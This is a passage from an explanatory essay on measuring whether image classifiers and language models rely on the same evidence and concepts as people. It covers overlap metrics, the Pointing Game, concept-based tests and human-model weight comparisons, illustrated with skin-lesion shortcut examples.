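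The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. GPT-5 mini scored highest overall at 0.88 and Gemma 3 27B lowest at 0.31. Newer or larger models weren't consistently better. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the human order exactly on the blood-alcohol task but scored −0.5 on the task about improving a classifier.

Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Three of the five studies ranked only three conditions. Half of the six possible orderings give a correlation of at least 0.5 with any fixed ranking, so a model that answered at random would often appear to agree. The differences among human participants were also sometimes small, as in the blood-alcohol study, where they scored 63.6 per cent with the best type of explanation and 59.0 per cent in the control group. The loan and film studies involved more comparisons, and all 14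 models trended in the same direction as people on both, which is better evidence that models can predict broad preferences.

Kenny and colleagues recommend using models to shortlist explanations before a human study, but they caution that similar rankings don't establish similar thought processes. Their experiments concern how useful an explanation is to its recipient, and they did not test whether a model can mark the evidence a dermatologist would mark on a photograph. If a hospital used a second model to supply those marks, both models might have learned from archives with the same ink, and their marks could match because both rely on that shortcut.

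## Measuring how far the two sets of evidence overlap

Once a threshold has turned the saliency map into a set of pixels, an analyst can count how many of those pixels fall inside the dermatologist's outline. The analyst can compute several ratios from this count, but a high ratio isn't always meaningful. If the lesion fills most of the photograph, even randomly chosen pixels will mostly fall inside it.

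### Three ratios from one count

Let *G* be the human evidence and *S* the model evidence, both as sets of pixels. The letters stand for "ground truth", a common name for annotations that researchers treat as correct, and "saliency". Boggust and colleagues define three metrics, each running from 0 to 1:

- *Intersection over union* (IoU) is |*G* ∩ *S*| / |*G* ∪ *S*|, the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them.
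- *Ground truth coverage* is |*G* ∩ *S*| / |*G*|, the share of the human evidence that the model also relied on.
- *Saliency coverage* is |*G* ∩ *S*| / |*S*|, the share of the model evidence that the person also marked.

Ground truth coverage corresponds to what engineers call recall, and saliency coverage to precision.

For example, suppose a photograph is divided into 100 equal cells. The lesion fills 20 cells, and the model relied on 25, of which 15 are in the lesion. There are 20 + 25 − 15 = 30 cells in at least one set, so the IoU is 15/30 = 0.50. Ground truth coverage is 15/20 = 0.75, which means the model used three quarters of the lesion. Saliency coverage is 15/25 = 0.60, so two fifths of the cells the model used were outside the lesion.

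The IoU alone would not show this. A model that relied on 10 cells, all inside the lesion, would also have an IoU of 10/20 = 0.50, and so would a model that relied on the whole lesion and 20 cells of surrounding skin (20/40). The two coverage metrics distinguish these models. The first uses half the lesion and no skin, so its ground truth coverage is 0.50 and its saliency coverage is 1.00. The second uses the whole lesion and an equal area of skin, so its ground truth coverage is 1.00 and its saliency coverage is 0.50.

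### Chance, object size and threshold

Suppose someone picks 25 of the 100 cells at random. On average, a fifth of them, or 5 cells, will fall in the lesion. That gives a saliency coverage of 0.20, a ground truth coverage of 0.25 and an IoU of about 0.13 (5/40). The model's scores in the example were three to four times as high.

The comparison changes with the size of the lesion. In a close-up where the lesion fills 80 cells, the same random choice has an expected saliency coverage of 0.80, higher than the real model's 0.60 on the smaller lesion. If the lesion fills only 4 cells and the analyst always keeps the 25 highest-scoring cells, the IoU can't exceed 4/25 = 0.16, even when the model relied on every cell of the lesion. Boggust and colleagues therefore advise against fixed-size sets when the annotations in a dataset vary a lot in size, but consider such sets acceptable when the sizes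 are similar, as in normalised medical images.

The measured overlap also depends on the threshold. If the 10 highest-scoring cells include 9 from the lesion, the top 25 include 15 and the top 50 include 19, the share of selected cells that lie in the lesion falls from 90% to 60% to 38% as the threshold is loosened.

| Cells kept | Cells shared with the lesion | IoU | Ground truth coverage | Saliency coverage |
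|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 19 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

The classifier, the photograph and the saliency map are the same in every row. An engineer who wanted to show that the model "looks at the lesion" could accurately report either 0.90 from the first row or 0.95 from the last.

The type of saliency map also affects the score. Boggust and colleagues found that methods that highlight continuous regions, such as Grad-CAM, often score higher than methods that highlight scattered pixels, such as plain gradients. They advise comparing scores only within one saliency method and one thresholding rule. The same model could easily have an IoU of 0.5 with Grad-CAM and 0.2 with plain gradients.

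### The Pointing Game

Looking only at the highest point on the map avoids the threshold. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) called this test the *Pointing Game* in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. The analyst names an object in the picture, computes the map for that object and finds the map's highest point. A point inside the annotation is a hit, and any other is a miss. The score is hits / (hits + misses), averaged over object categories. They also widened each annotation by 15 pixels to make the comparison fairer to coarse maps.

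Zhang and colleagues designed the Pointing Game to compare saliency methods, and its score doesn't depend on whether the classifier was right. It also doesn't require the map to cover the whole object, so a model that identifies a tractor by its tyre can get full marks. This makes it useful alongside the IoU. If the highest-scoring cell in the lesion example contained ink, the Pointing Game would record a miss even though the IoU is 0.50. But one noisy pixel can also cause a miss.

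A random point hits the lesion 20 per cent of the time in the example, but random placement is too easy a standard because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Zhang and colleagues included a baseline that always pointed at the centre of the image. It scored 69.5 per cent on a standard collection of everyday photographs. The best result for any saliency method was 85.1 per cent, but one method scored 68.1 per cent with one network, slightly worse than the centre baseline, which doesn't use the network at all. When they kept only the cases where the object filled less than a quarter of the image and another type of object was also present, the centre baseline fell to 42.6 per cent and the best method to 72.3, so the gap between them roughly doubled.

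Clinical photographs of single lesions are probably closer to the easy cases. If nearly every lesion is in the middle, pointing at the centre will score nearly 100 per cent, so we learn little about the classifier from a hit and more from a miss. The set-based metrics have the same problem. If the 20-cell lesion always lies within the central 25 cells, a map that highlights those 25 cells in every photograph has an IoU of 0.80, well above the model's 0.50.

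The original game has another gap, which *Grad-CAM* (2016) tried to close. Zhang and colleagues tested methods only on objects that were in the picture, so a method wasn't penalized if it would also have highlighted something when asked for an absent object. The revised game computes maps for the classifier's top five predictions and lets a method reject a class if the map's highest value falls below a threshold. This reintroduces a threshold, which the original game had avoided.

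A perfect score may be out of reach because people don't fully agree with each other. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares four models' attention maps with records of where people looked, and reports the results as percentages of a human ceiling. For several metrics, the ceiling is how well the average heat map from half the participants predicts the average from the other half. For the main correlation measure, it was only 0.27 on one task and 0.25 on the other, and it fell to 0.24 and 0.20 after the study corrected for the general tendency to look at the centre. A model's correlation of 0.20 on the first task would look poor against a maximum of 1, but it is about 74 per cent of the uncorrected ceiling. A hospital could estimate a similar ceiling by asking two dermatologists to outline the same lesions. If their outlines had an IoU of 0.70 with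 each other, a model's IoU of 0.50 would look considerably better than it does against a maximum of 1.

### Eight patterns

The metrics are more useful when an analyst also considers whether the model was right. Boggust and colleagues sorted and inspected examples from image and text tasks and identified eight recurring patterns. In the table, GTC is ground truth coverage and SC is saliency coverage.

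| Pattern | Model's answer | Scores | Example | What an analyst should check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human aligned | Right | High IoU | Almost every pixel in the box around a trailer truck mattered | Which property of the region counted, such as shape or colour |
| Sufficient subset | Right | High SC, low GTC | The tyre mattered most for "tractor" | Whether that part is enough in other pictures, and whether the annotation includes too much |
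| Sufficient context | Right | Low IoU | A helmet led to "snowmobile" | Whether the answer survives without the context, and whether the annotation is wrong |
| Context dependent | Right | High GTC, low SC | The model used both a streetcar and the tracks around it | Whether the surroundings are sound evidence and will be present in use |
| Confuser | Wrong | High IoU | The label was "moped" and the model's answer was "motor scooter" | Whether the label is wrong or ambiguous |
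| Insufficient subset | Wrong | High SC, low GTC | Two dogs sat in a shopping cart, and their faces led to "whippet" | What the model ignored in the rest of the region |
| Distractor | Wrong | Low IoU | A church behind a moped led to "church" | Whether the picture has a second valid label, and whether similar backgrounds cause other errors |
| Context confusion | Wrong | High GTC, low SC | A field beside a trailer truck contributed to "harvester" | Whether changing the surroundings changes the answer |

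The eight patterns are four kinds of overlap, each split by whether the model's answer is right or wrong. The ink classifier's correct verdicts on marked melanomas would be cases of sufficient context, the group to check first when looking for shortcuts. Its mistakes on unmarked melanomas could fall into any of the four wrong-answer groups, because those images have no ink for the map to highlight.

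Some answers count as wrong only because the label is at fault. Besides the moped, Boggust and colleagues give the example of a beer review where the model relied on nearly every word about the aroma and predicted a strongly positive score. The sentence was positive, but the reviewer had given the aroma only 0.6 out of 1. Sorting the errors by IoU brings such cases to the top, so an analyst can review them and decide whether to correct the label.

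"High" and "low" have no fixed cut-offs in these definitions, and Boggust and colleagues recommend choosing them from the distribution of scores for the method in use. The lesion example, with scores of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.60, may not clearly fit any pattern. The definitions also overlap. The IoU can never exceed either coverage score, so the tractor with low ground truth coverage must also have a low IoU, which is the stated condition for sufficient context. An analyst can avoid this by checking the two coverage scores first and reserving "sufficient context" and "distractor" for cases where all three scores are low.

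A user can also run the comparison in reverse, marking any region of a picture and asking which of the model's possible answers has the most similar evidence, rather than scoring the model's prediction against a fixed annotation. Boggust and colleagues did this with a photograph of an otterhound and a network that distinguishes 1,000 classes. When they marked the dog's face and body, the top three classes were all dog breeds, though none was otterhound. Marking only the snout still returned dog breeds. Marking a person's hat returned *sombrero*, *cowboy hat* and *bonnet*. Marking a hand returned *cleaver*, *notebook* and *space bar*, which suggests that the network may associate those objects with the hands that often hold or touch them. This is an easy way to find associations worth testing, although it would reveal much less about a skin classifier with only two possible answers.

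### One score for a whole model

A hospital choosing a classifier needs to know how it behaves over thousands of photographs. Bang and colleagues therefore average the overlap over a dataset. If *Aᵢ* is the overlap on photograph *i* and there are *N* photographs, the *explanation alignment score* is

(*A*₁ + *A*₂ + … + *A_N*) / *N*

where *A* can be either the IoU or the Pointing Game result. With the Pointing Game, the score is simply the share of decisions in which the model's most important feature lay inside the human evidence. They propose reporting it next to accuracy, as a measure of how often a model decides for the right reasons.

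They first tested the score on the two handwritten-digit networks, one of which had learned to rely on the coloured square in the corner. They computed it on the pictures whose colours matched the digits, where accuracy did not reveal this reliance. They used plain gradients and counted the digit's pixels as the human evidence.

| | Sound network | Network that learned the colours |
|---|---|---|
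| Most important feature on the digit | 69.9% | 4.8% |
| Most important feature in the square | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Average IoU with the digit | 0.294 | 0.087 |
| Average IoU with the square | 0.001 | 0.222 |

The separation is very clear, and somewhat surprising after the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, where saliency maps highlighted the watermark whether or not a network had learned to use it. Here the sound network's most important feature was never in the square, although its training pictures had contained squares of random colours. Clark and colleagues didn't test plain gradients, and a solid square on a tiny picture of a digit is a simpler case than a watermark on a photograph of a dog.

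The sound network's own scores were not very high. Its most important feature was off the digit in 30 per cent of the pictures, and its average IoU was below 0.3. Some of this mismatch may be noise in the gradients, but some of the features off the digit may be good evidence. The empty space on the left of a 3 distinguishes it from an 8, but an annotation that includes only the digit's pixels leaves that space out.

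The next experiment used a bias from a real dataset. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, people with black hair are more likely to be smiling than people with blond hair. Bang and colleagues exaggerated this bias to a ratio of 100 to 1 in the training data and 10 to 1 in the test data, and trained a network to tell whether a person was smiling. They trained a second network on data where smiles were equally common with both hair colours.

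The biased network was right 93.6 per cent of the time on the biased test data and the balanced one 91.8 per cent, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the wrong network. The biased network fell to 66.2 per cent on balanced test data. It was almost perfect on smiling people with black hair and unsmiling people with blond hair, but was right only 15 and 47 per cent of the time on the two groups that broke the pattern.

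The explanation alignment score revealed a difference between the two networks without the balanced data. With the mouth as the human evidence, the feature that Grad-CAM identified as most important was in the mouth region in 0 per cent of pictures for the biased network, against 26.3 per cent for the balanced network. Bang and colleagues argue that the score's advantage is that nobody had to suspect hair colour in advance.

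I think this claim is only partly right. A developer still has to decide what the right evidence is, and 26.3 per cent would look alarming without the biased network for comparison. Since cheeks and eyes can also reveal a smile, a low score for the mouth shows that the model relied on something else, but not whether it used a shortcut. Both experiments also measured the score on data that contained the shortcut, which is the easier case. Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps revealed little about a shortcut when the images didn't contain it.

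An average can also hide a problem that affects only a few photographs. Suppose a skin classifier has an IoU of 0.60 on every unmarked lesion and 0 on every lesion with ink beside it. If 5 per cent of the photographs contain ink, the average is 0.57, which is so close to 0.60 that the problem would be easy to miss. An analyst also has to look at the spread of the scores or sort the photographs by the patterns above.

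### Three classifiers with the same accuracy

In a third experiment, Bang and colleagues trained three copies of the smile classifier on the balanced data. Each was right on 92 or 93 per cent of the test pictures. This time they compared each model's Grad-CAM maps with separate annotations for several parts of the face.

| Most important feature inside | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
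| Mouth | 84.0% | 0.2% | 39.0% |
| Nose | 2.0% | 54.3% | 29.8% |
| Eyes | 0.0% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Hair | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Skin | 99.4% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Model A relied on the mouth, B mainly on the nose area, and C on both. Size again affects the scores in the row for skin. The skin annotation covers the whole face, including the mouth and nose, so all three models score almost perfectly and readers can't use that row to tell them apart.

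Model B also shows that scoring a model against a single region can mislead. Its mouth score of 0.2 per cent is almost the same as that of the network biased by hair colour, yet B learned from balanced data and hardly ever relied on hair. The two experiments took their mouth regions from different annotations, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, a developer who had scored B against the mouth alone could have rejected it as biased. Comparing the mouth with the nose and the hair showed what B was doing, but a developer can make that comparison only after thinking to test those regions.

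Bang and colleagues suggest using such differences to choose between equally accurate models. If many people in the pictures will be wearing masks, they would prefer a model that relies on more than the mouth. But most masks also cover the nose, so B might be no better than A, and it would be better to test all three models on pictures of people in masks. Bang and colleagues also suggest combining models that rely on different features, so that covering one part of the face doesn't disable the whole system.

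The same reasoning would apply to skin lesions. Three classifiers might be equally accurate on a hospital's archive while one relies on the lesion's border, another on its centre, and the third on the surrounding skin. Their accuracy on the archive is no reason to prefer any of them, but the hospital may know that its clinic photographs lesions under different lighting or crops them more tightly. It can then choose the model whose evidence will still be visible in the clinic's photographs. A Grad-CAM map is only enough to pick a candidate, because its blocks are too coarse to separate neighbouring features reliably. The hospital would want to confirm the choice by removing or altering the feature and checking whether the model's prediction changes.

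The three models had the same design and training data. If ordinary variation between training runs is enough to make one model rely on the mouth and another on the nose, an explanation alignment score applies only to the trained model it was measured on, and a supplier who retrains a classifier can't assume the old score still holds. Three models are too few to estimate how often this happens.

### Later uses and revisions

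Researchers have since tried to remove the threshold from the IoU. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, cite the explanation alignment score as an earlier way of identifying bias from many maps, and propose a version that works directly on continuous maps. They scale each map so that its values sum to 1. If *mᵢ* and *nᵢ* are the scaled values of the two maps at pixel *i*, the score is

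Σ *mᵢnᵢ* / Σ ((*mᵢ* + *nᵢ*)/2)²

where the sums run over all pixels. Identical maps score 1 and maps with nothing in common score 0. An annotation can serve as one of the maps, with equal values inside the outline and zero outside.

In the lesion example, where the lesion covers 20 cells, the model uses 25 and 15 are shared, the formula gives 0.03/0.0375 = 0.80, compared with an ordinary IoU of 0.50. For a random choice of cells that shares 5 with the lesion, it gives 0.01/0.0275, or about 0.36, compared with an ordinary IoU of 0.13. Both versions run from 0 to 1, but a fairly good score on one can be close to chance on the other.

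Serianni and colleagues tested their metric on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures pasted onto photographs of land or water. They varied the share of training birds that appeared on the matching background from 50 to 100 per cent, and trained 20 networks at each level. As the share rose, the average overlap between the Grad-CAM maps and the birds fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background fell from 81 to 21 per cent. They describe the two declines as almost exactly proportional, but the overlap fell by 42 per cent and the accuracy by 74 per cent. The metric falls as the bias grows, but an engineer who relied on it would underestimate the loss of accuracy, perhaps partly because chance overlap keeps the score well above zero.

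Serianni and colleagues also use the formula to compare two maps from the same model, which requires no annotation. In CelebA, blond hair and wavy hair have similar correlations with the label "male", but the model's map for blond hair was closer to its map for "male" than its map for wavy hair was. This suggests that the model used some of the same features to predict blond hair and "male", which the labels alone would not show. To run a similar check on skin lesions, an analyst would need a network trained to recognise ink as well as melanoma. They acknowledge that maps show only location, so two attributes in the same place will score high even when the model uses different properties for each.

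The original saliency coverage counts every pixel in the model's set equally, but other measures weight pixels by importance. Suppose that 24 of the 25 cells in the lesion example have an importance of 1, and the other, outside the lesion, contains ink and has an importance of 30. Saliency coverage is still 0.60, but only 15/54, or 28 per cent, of the total importance lies in the lesion. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) reports a weighted measure like this. It also reports *annotation coverage*, the share of annotated boxes in which the map highlights at least some part. This suits a scan with several abnormalities, where a doctor wants to know whether the model missed one completely. A map that highlighted the entire scan would score perfectly, so annotation coverage is only useful together with a measure that penalises highlighting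 outside the boxes.

Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) provide the most systematic study of these choices in *Unpacking the Evaluators*. They represented the same objects from four datasets as regions, boundaries, bounding boxes and points, and compared each representation with maps from four saliency methods. Their metrics included the IoU, the Pointing Game and a distance between the two shapes. Distance can distinguish a map just outside the lesion from one in the far corner of the image, although both have an IoU of 0.

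The Pointing Game was very stable across thresholds, as expected, since it depends on the highest point. The IoU was moderately sensitive, and the distance measure was the most sensitive. Karagoz and colleagues also compared "hard" versions of the metrics, which apply a threshold, with "soft" versions, which use the continuous scores. On simple two-dimensional shapes, the two versions' rankings agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.67. On chest CT scans, the correlation was −0.17, and for three of the four saliency methods, the best-matching type of annotation differed between the two versions.

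Other results seem to conflict with this, but they come from ranking models, whereas Karagoz and colleagues ranked combinations of saliency method and annotation. Bang and colleagues found that the IoU and the Pointing Game ranked 195 image classifiers in much the same order, and the five additional metrics in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* put its four models in largely the same order. The metrics are probably fairly dependable for comparing how closely models agree with people when everything else stays the same, but much less so for judging an isolated score.

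Karagoz and colleagues recommend matching the metric to the kind of map, for example by using overlap with a region for maps that highlight compact areas. They also recommend reporting several metrics and how much each depends on the threshold. Matching the metric to the map carries a risk, because an engineer who looks at the maps and then picks the annotation and metric that suit them is likely to get a higher score, whatever the model relied on. It would be safer to fix the annotation, metric and threshold before computing any scores, and to report a centred map's score under the same rules.

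## Comparing concepts and trade-offs

Overlap metrics compare the locations that a model and a person treat as important, so a model can score perfectly for the wrong reason. A program that recognises apples could have perfect saliency coverage but respond only to redness, so it would accept a red ball and reject a green apple.

The same thing could happen with skin lesions if a hospital photographed suspected melanomas with a camera that adds a slight blue tint, and all other lesions with an ordinary camera. The tint would cover the lesion too, so a classifier could rely on the tint and still produce a saliency map that matches the dermatologist's outline.

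### Shortcuts inside the correct region

*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) demonstrates the problem with coloured handwritten digits. Each digit had its own colour in the training pictures, but not in the test pictures. A simple network was right on 100 per cent of the training pictures and 23 per cent of the test pictures. When it labelled a zero as a nine, the zero had the colour of the training nines. The Grad-CAM map highlighted the zero but did not indicate that its colour mattered.

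They then tried to correct a network by correcting its maps. They generated scenes of simple objects in three classes, one of which always contained a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube was always grey in the training scenes but could be any colour in the test scenes. The network scored 99.6 per cent on new scenes with the same bias and 70.3 per cent on the test scenes. Next, they penalised the network during training whenever its map highlighted areas outside the relevant objects. The maps improved, but test accuracy rose only to 70.8 per cent.

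Corrections worked better on a system that first turns the scene into a table of objects, with their shape, size, colour and material, and then classifies the scene from the table. Users can refer to colour directly in their feedback on this system. Its test accuracy rose from 81.7 to 91.3 per cent when the researchers supplied the true class rules as feedback. The test was favourable because real users may not know the true rules, and the part that builds the table had already learned from labelled scenes.

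A blanket rule, "never use grey", had a more mixed effect. Accuracy on the class with the grey cube rose from 53 to 84 per cent, but the average over all three classes rose only from 81.7 to 83.3, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96 to about 83 per cent. Correcting locations did help on a larger set with seven classes, where it raised the ordinary network's test accuracy from 84.5 to 89.3 per cent.

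### Testing for a concept that an expert names

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to test an existing network for a concept such as "irregular border". The analyst collects photographs that show the concept (about 30 in some of the experiments) and a set of random photographs. Each photograph produces a list of numbers, or activations, in a chosen layer of the network. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations, and the *concept activation vector* **v** points at right angles to the boundary between them, towards the concept's activations.

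The analyst then checks whether moving the activations in that direction would raise the melanoma score. If **g** is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations, the sensitivity is the dot product **g** · **v**. For a layer of two neurons with **v** = (0.6, 0.8) and **g** = (0.5, −0.2), the sensitivity is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so a little more of the concept would raise the score. The overall result is the share of melanoma photographs with a positive sensitivity. Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with new random photographs, typically 500 times. They accept a concept only if its result differs consistently from 0.5.

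Because the result counts only signs, a concept that barely affects the score, but always in the same direction, gets a perfect 1. The result also depends on which examples the expert chooses. When Kim and colleagues learned a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three pictures showed pinstripes, presumably because executives wear suits. Similarly, if most of a dermatologist's examples of irregular borders have ink beside them, her vector will partly represent ink.

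### Building the concepts into the model

*Concept bottleneck models* leave less to interpretation. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) train one part of a network to predict concepts from an image and another to predict the answer from those concepts alone. For knee X-rays, they used ten features that radiologists assess to grade arthritis, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that value, and the predicted grade changes accordingly.

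The bottleneck caused little loss of accuracy in these tests. In grading knees, the best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.42 of a grade, against 0.44 for a standard network. In classifying photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour as the concepts, the best bottleneck model was wrong 19.9 per cent of the time and the standard network 17.5 per cent. Koh and colleagues also tried to read the knee concepts out of the standard network with a linear method, but the error was considerably higher than in the bottleneck models (0.68 against about 0.53). This result is a warning for users of concept activation vectors, which rely on the network representing the concept along a single direction.

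Experts have to spend time labeling the concepts in the training images. The bird labels were so noisy that Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the attributes that appeared in most photographs of that species. This would not work for melanomas, because they differ from one another in the features a dermatologist needs to record.

Designers also have to decide how much weight training should give to correct concepts relative to correct answers. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) acknowledges that its results depend heavily on this weight, which was 1 for the knee dataset and 0.01 for the bird dataset. A low weight leaves the network freer to reshape concepts to improve the final answer. Even accurate concepts can rest on a shortcut. If ragged lesions usually have ink beside them, the unit labelled "ragged border" may respond to the ink, and a test set from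 the same archive won't reveal this.

### Reading concepts from internal activity

Experts may not think of every concept a classifier uses, so some recent methods extract concepts from the classifier itself. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to reconstruct the classifier's internal activity from a small number of active units. Ideally, each unit responds to one recognisable thing. The language model GPT-4.1 names each unit based on ten pictures that activate it strongly and ten that don't. It then labels up to 1,000 pictures for whether the named concept is present, and a new bottleneck model learns from those labels.

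One of their tests used photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion, for which the method produced 73 concepts. The original classifier's balanced accuracy, which gives each kind of lesion equal weight, was 75.4 per cent. The bottleneck model reached 70.1 per cent when about five concepts had to account for at least 95 per cent of a decision, and averaged 71.5 per cent across limits of five to thirty concepts. The best competing method reached 64.6 per cent with five concepts. At their reported prices, naming and marking all 73 concepts cost about 12 dollars, far less than a dermatologist would charge.

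The model ranked a picture with a given concept above one without it 81 per cent of the time, but only 67 per cent for the worst tenth of concepts. GPT-4.1 had labelled the pictures for these concepts, and a dermatologist's labels would have been better evidence. Some of the concept names were also doubtful. Several minor concepts for ordinary moles referred to skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 misread the highlighting around the mole.

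Another problem is *leakage*, where concept scores carry information about the answer that is unrelated to the concepts' names. De Santis and colleagues tested for this by replacing the bird concepts with random words. The real concepts gave better accuracy when three to five could contribute to a decision, but the random words did about as well when ten or more could. An accurate model could therefore come with a long list of sensible medical terms that don't explain its decisions.

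The model misclassified one photograph as basal cell carcinoma, a different skin cancer, when its unit for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" was active. Setting that unit to zero corrected the classification. This shows that the classification depended on the unit, but not that the unit detects nests. Bluish ink might well activate it. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no systematic way to check whether a model has learned its concepts as intended. The bottleneck is also a new classifier built on the original classifier's activations, so the two may rely on different concepts.

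*Concepts from Representations* (2026) also extracts concepts with a sparse autoencoder, but then uses a language model to score them and discards those with low scores. The language model is instructed to give high scores only to concepts that are visible, useful for telling classes apart and free of shortcuts. This filtering is reasonable for building a better classifier, but it would be a mistake in an audit of an existing one, because the auditor needs to see shortcuts such as "ink beside the lesion".

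### Whether a model's confusions follow human categories

People also organise concepts. A schnauzer is a dog and a dog is an animal, and mistaking a schnauzer for a terrier is a smaller error than mistaking it for a lorry. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) compare this organisation with a model's confusions. They start from a graph that experts have already agreed on, with specific concepts at the bottom and general ones at the top. They assign the model's probability for each possible answer to the matching concept, and give each higher concept the sum of the values below it. They assume that a model confuses things it represents as similar.

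They define three metrics:

- *Abstraction match* is the average fall in the model's uncertainty from one level of the graph to a more general one. Uncertainty here is the entropy *H* = −Σ *v* log *v*, where *v* runs over the values at that level.
- *Concept co-confusion* measures how evenly the model divides its probability between two concepts, averaged over the dataset. A split of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.97, and a split of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.47.
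- *Subgraph preference* is the share of cases in which the highest value in one part of the graph exceeds the highest value in another.

Suppose a classifier gives melanoma a probability of 0.6 for each of two melanoma photographs. It gives the remaining 0.4 to ordinary mole for photograph A and to basal cell carcinoma for photograph B. Both answers have an entropy of 0.97 bits. One graph might group lesions by cell type, which puts melanomas and moles together because both arise from pigment cells. Another might group them into malignant and benign.

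| | Abstraction match, grouped by cell type | Abstraction match, grouped by malignancy |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph A (melanoma or mole) | 0.97 | 0 |
| Photograph B (melanoma or basal cell carcinoma) | 0 | 0.97 |

The confusion in photograph A is harmless when lesions are grouped by cell type, because all the probability belongs to pigment-cell lesions. But it is the more dangerous of the two for the patient, because a doctor might leave a melanoma in place. A hospital would have to choose the graph that fits its decision before it could interpret the metric.

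Boggust and colleagues encountered this in a study of a network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. The network confused sharks with whales and dolphins, which counts as a serious error in a graph that separates fish from mammals but seems sensible for pictures of large grey sea animals. Other confusions were harder to excuse, and half of all its mistakes came from pictures where it divided its probability among at least four unrelated concepts. It settled on one class or at least one higher-level group in nearly half of its decisions, but these contained only 18 per cent of its mistakes. It did better with people, where moving from babies, boys, girls, men and women up to the general concept of people removed 74 per cent of its uncertainty.

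The next case study measured how specific the answers of older language models, such as BERT and GPT-2, are. An existing benchmark compares one specific answer with one general answer, such as "Alberta" and "Canada" for the location of a ski resort. On locations, the larger BERT model ranked the specific answer higher 42 per cent of the time. When the researchers compared every more specific place with every more general one, the figure rose to 97 per cent. Part of that increase may come from the size of the two sets, since the metric takes the highest value from each and there are usually more specific places than general ones. Three language-model researchers who explored the results also found surprising confusions, such as lawyer with painter, and suspected that the training data was the cause.

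In the last case study, four medical coding specialists used the method to examine a dataset before any model was trained on it. The dataset contained 3,372 hospital notes with diagnosis and procedure codes, and the graph was the International Classification of Diseases, with 21,116 concepts. The specialists found few codes for pregnancy and childbirth, which could hurt a model's performance in a maternity clinic. They also found that vague "unspecified" codes often occurred together. Coders are supposed to be as precise as possible, but a model could score well on this dataset by learning to assign vague codes.

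Only seven specialists took part in the language-model and medical studies, which didn't compare the method with others, so we can't tell how much the specialists would have found without it. The method also depends on the model being unsure. The ink classifier is confidently right about marked melanomas, so it would produce few confusions to analyse. It also has only two possible answers, malignant and benign, so there would be hardly any graph to compare those confusions with. An analyst also can't tell from a confusion between sharks and whales whether colour, shape or background caused it, and so still needs the concept tests above.

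### Comparing how people and models weigh things

A person and a language model can use the same concepts but weigh them differently. In *XChoice*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to measure this difference for decisions under a constraint, such as dividing a day among activities. They fit the same mathematical model of choice to people's decisions and to a language model's, then compare the fitted weights.

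The human data came from 4,307 respondents to the American Time Use Survey, who had recorded how they divided the 1,440 minutes of a day among work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and everything else. Five language models received descriptions of the same people and proposed a schedule for each. The fitting procedure then searched for the weights on age, sex, education, earnings, race and marital status that best reproduced the schedules. For example, a positive "work" weight on being married would mean that, other things being equal, married people spend more time on work relative to "everything else" than people without a partner do.

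Qi and colleagues compare two lists of weights using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when the patterns are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Claude 3.7 came closest to people, with 0.78 for work. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.42 for leisure but was negative for the other two activities, and Qwen 2.5 was negative for all three.

Qwen's result is not as poor as it looks, because the similarities include weights for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, who made up about 1 per cent of the sample, or roughly 40 people. Qi and colleagues leave both groups out of their main charts because the estimates are so unreliable. Without these groups, the published weights give Qwen similarities of about 0.69 for leisure, 0.54 for work and 0.16 for sleep.

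Among the larger groups, the human and model weights differed most for Black and married people. The human weights for Black respondents were positive for all three activities. For leisure, the human weight was 0.16, while all five models had negative weights. The human weights for married respondents were all clearly negative, including −0.24 for work, while GPT-4o's weight for work was slightly positive at 0.05.

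Some of this could come from the prompt. The models were told to maximise happiness on a typical day, but the respondents had recorded one actual day, on which at least a quarter of them did no work. The published prompt also omits marital status. The real prompt probably included it, because GPT-4o's schedules varied with marital status, but if it didn't, the models couldn't take a spouse into account.

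The researchers then tried to correct GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 by adding research findings about race or marriage to the prompt.

| Model | Group | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Black | −0.83 | −0.78 |
| GPT-4o | Married | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Black | −0.77 | −0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Married | 0.70 | −0.02 |

Only one of these changes is a clear success. The similarities for Black people hardly changed, and DeepSeek's good match for married people disappeared. The −0.83 is also doubtful, because the weights published elsewhere in the paper give about +0.40 for the same comparison. The added findings may be part of the problem. For example, for a 53-year-old Black man with an advanced degree, the search returned three findings about how urban African American adolescents spend their time.

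### Equal weights and equal processes

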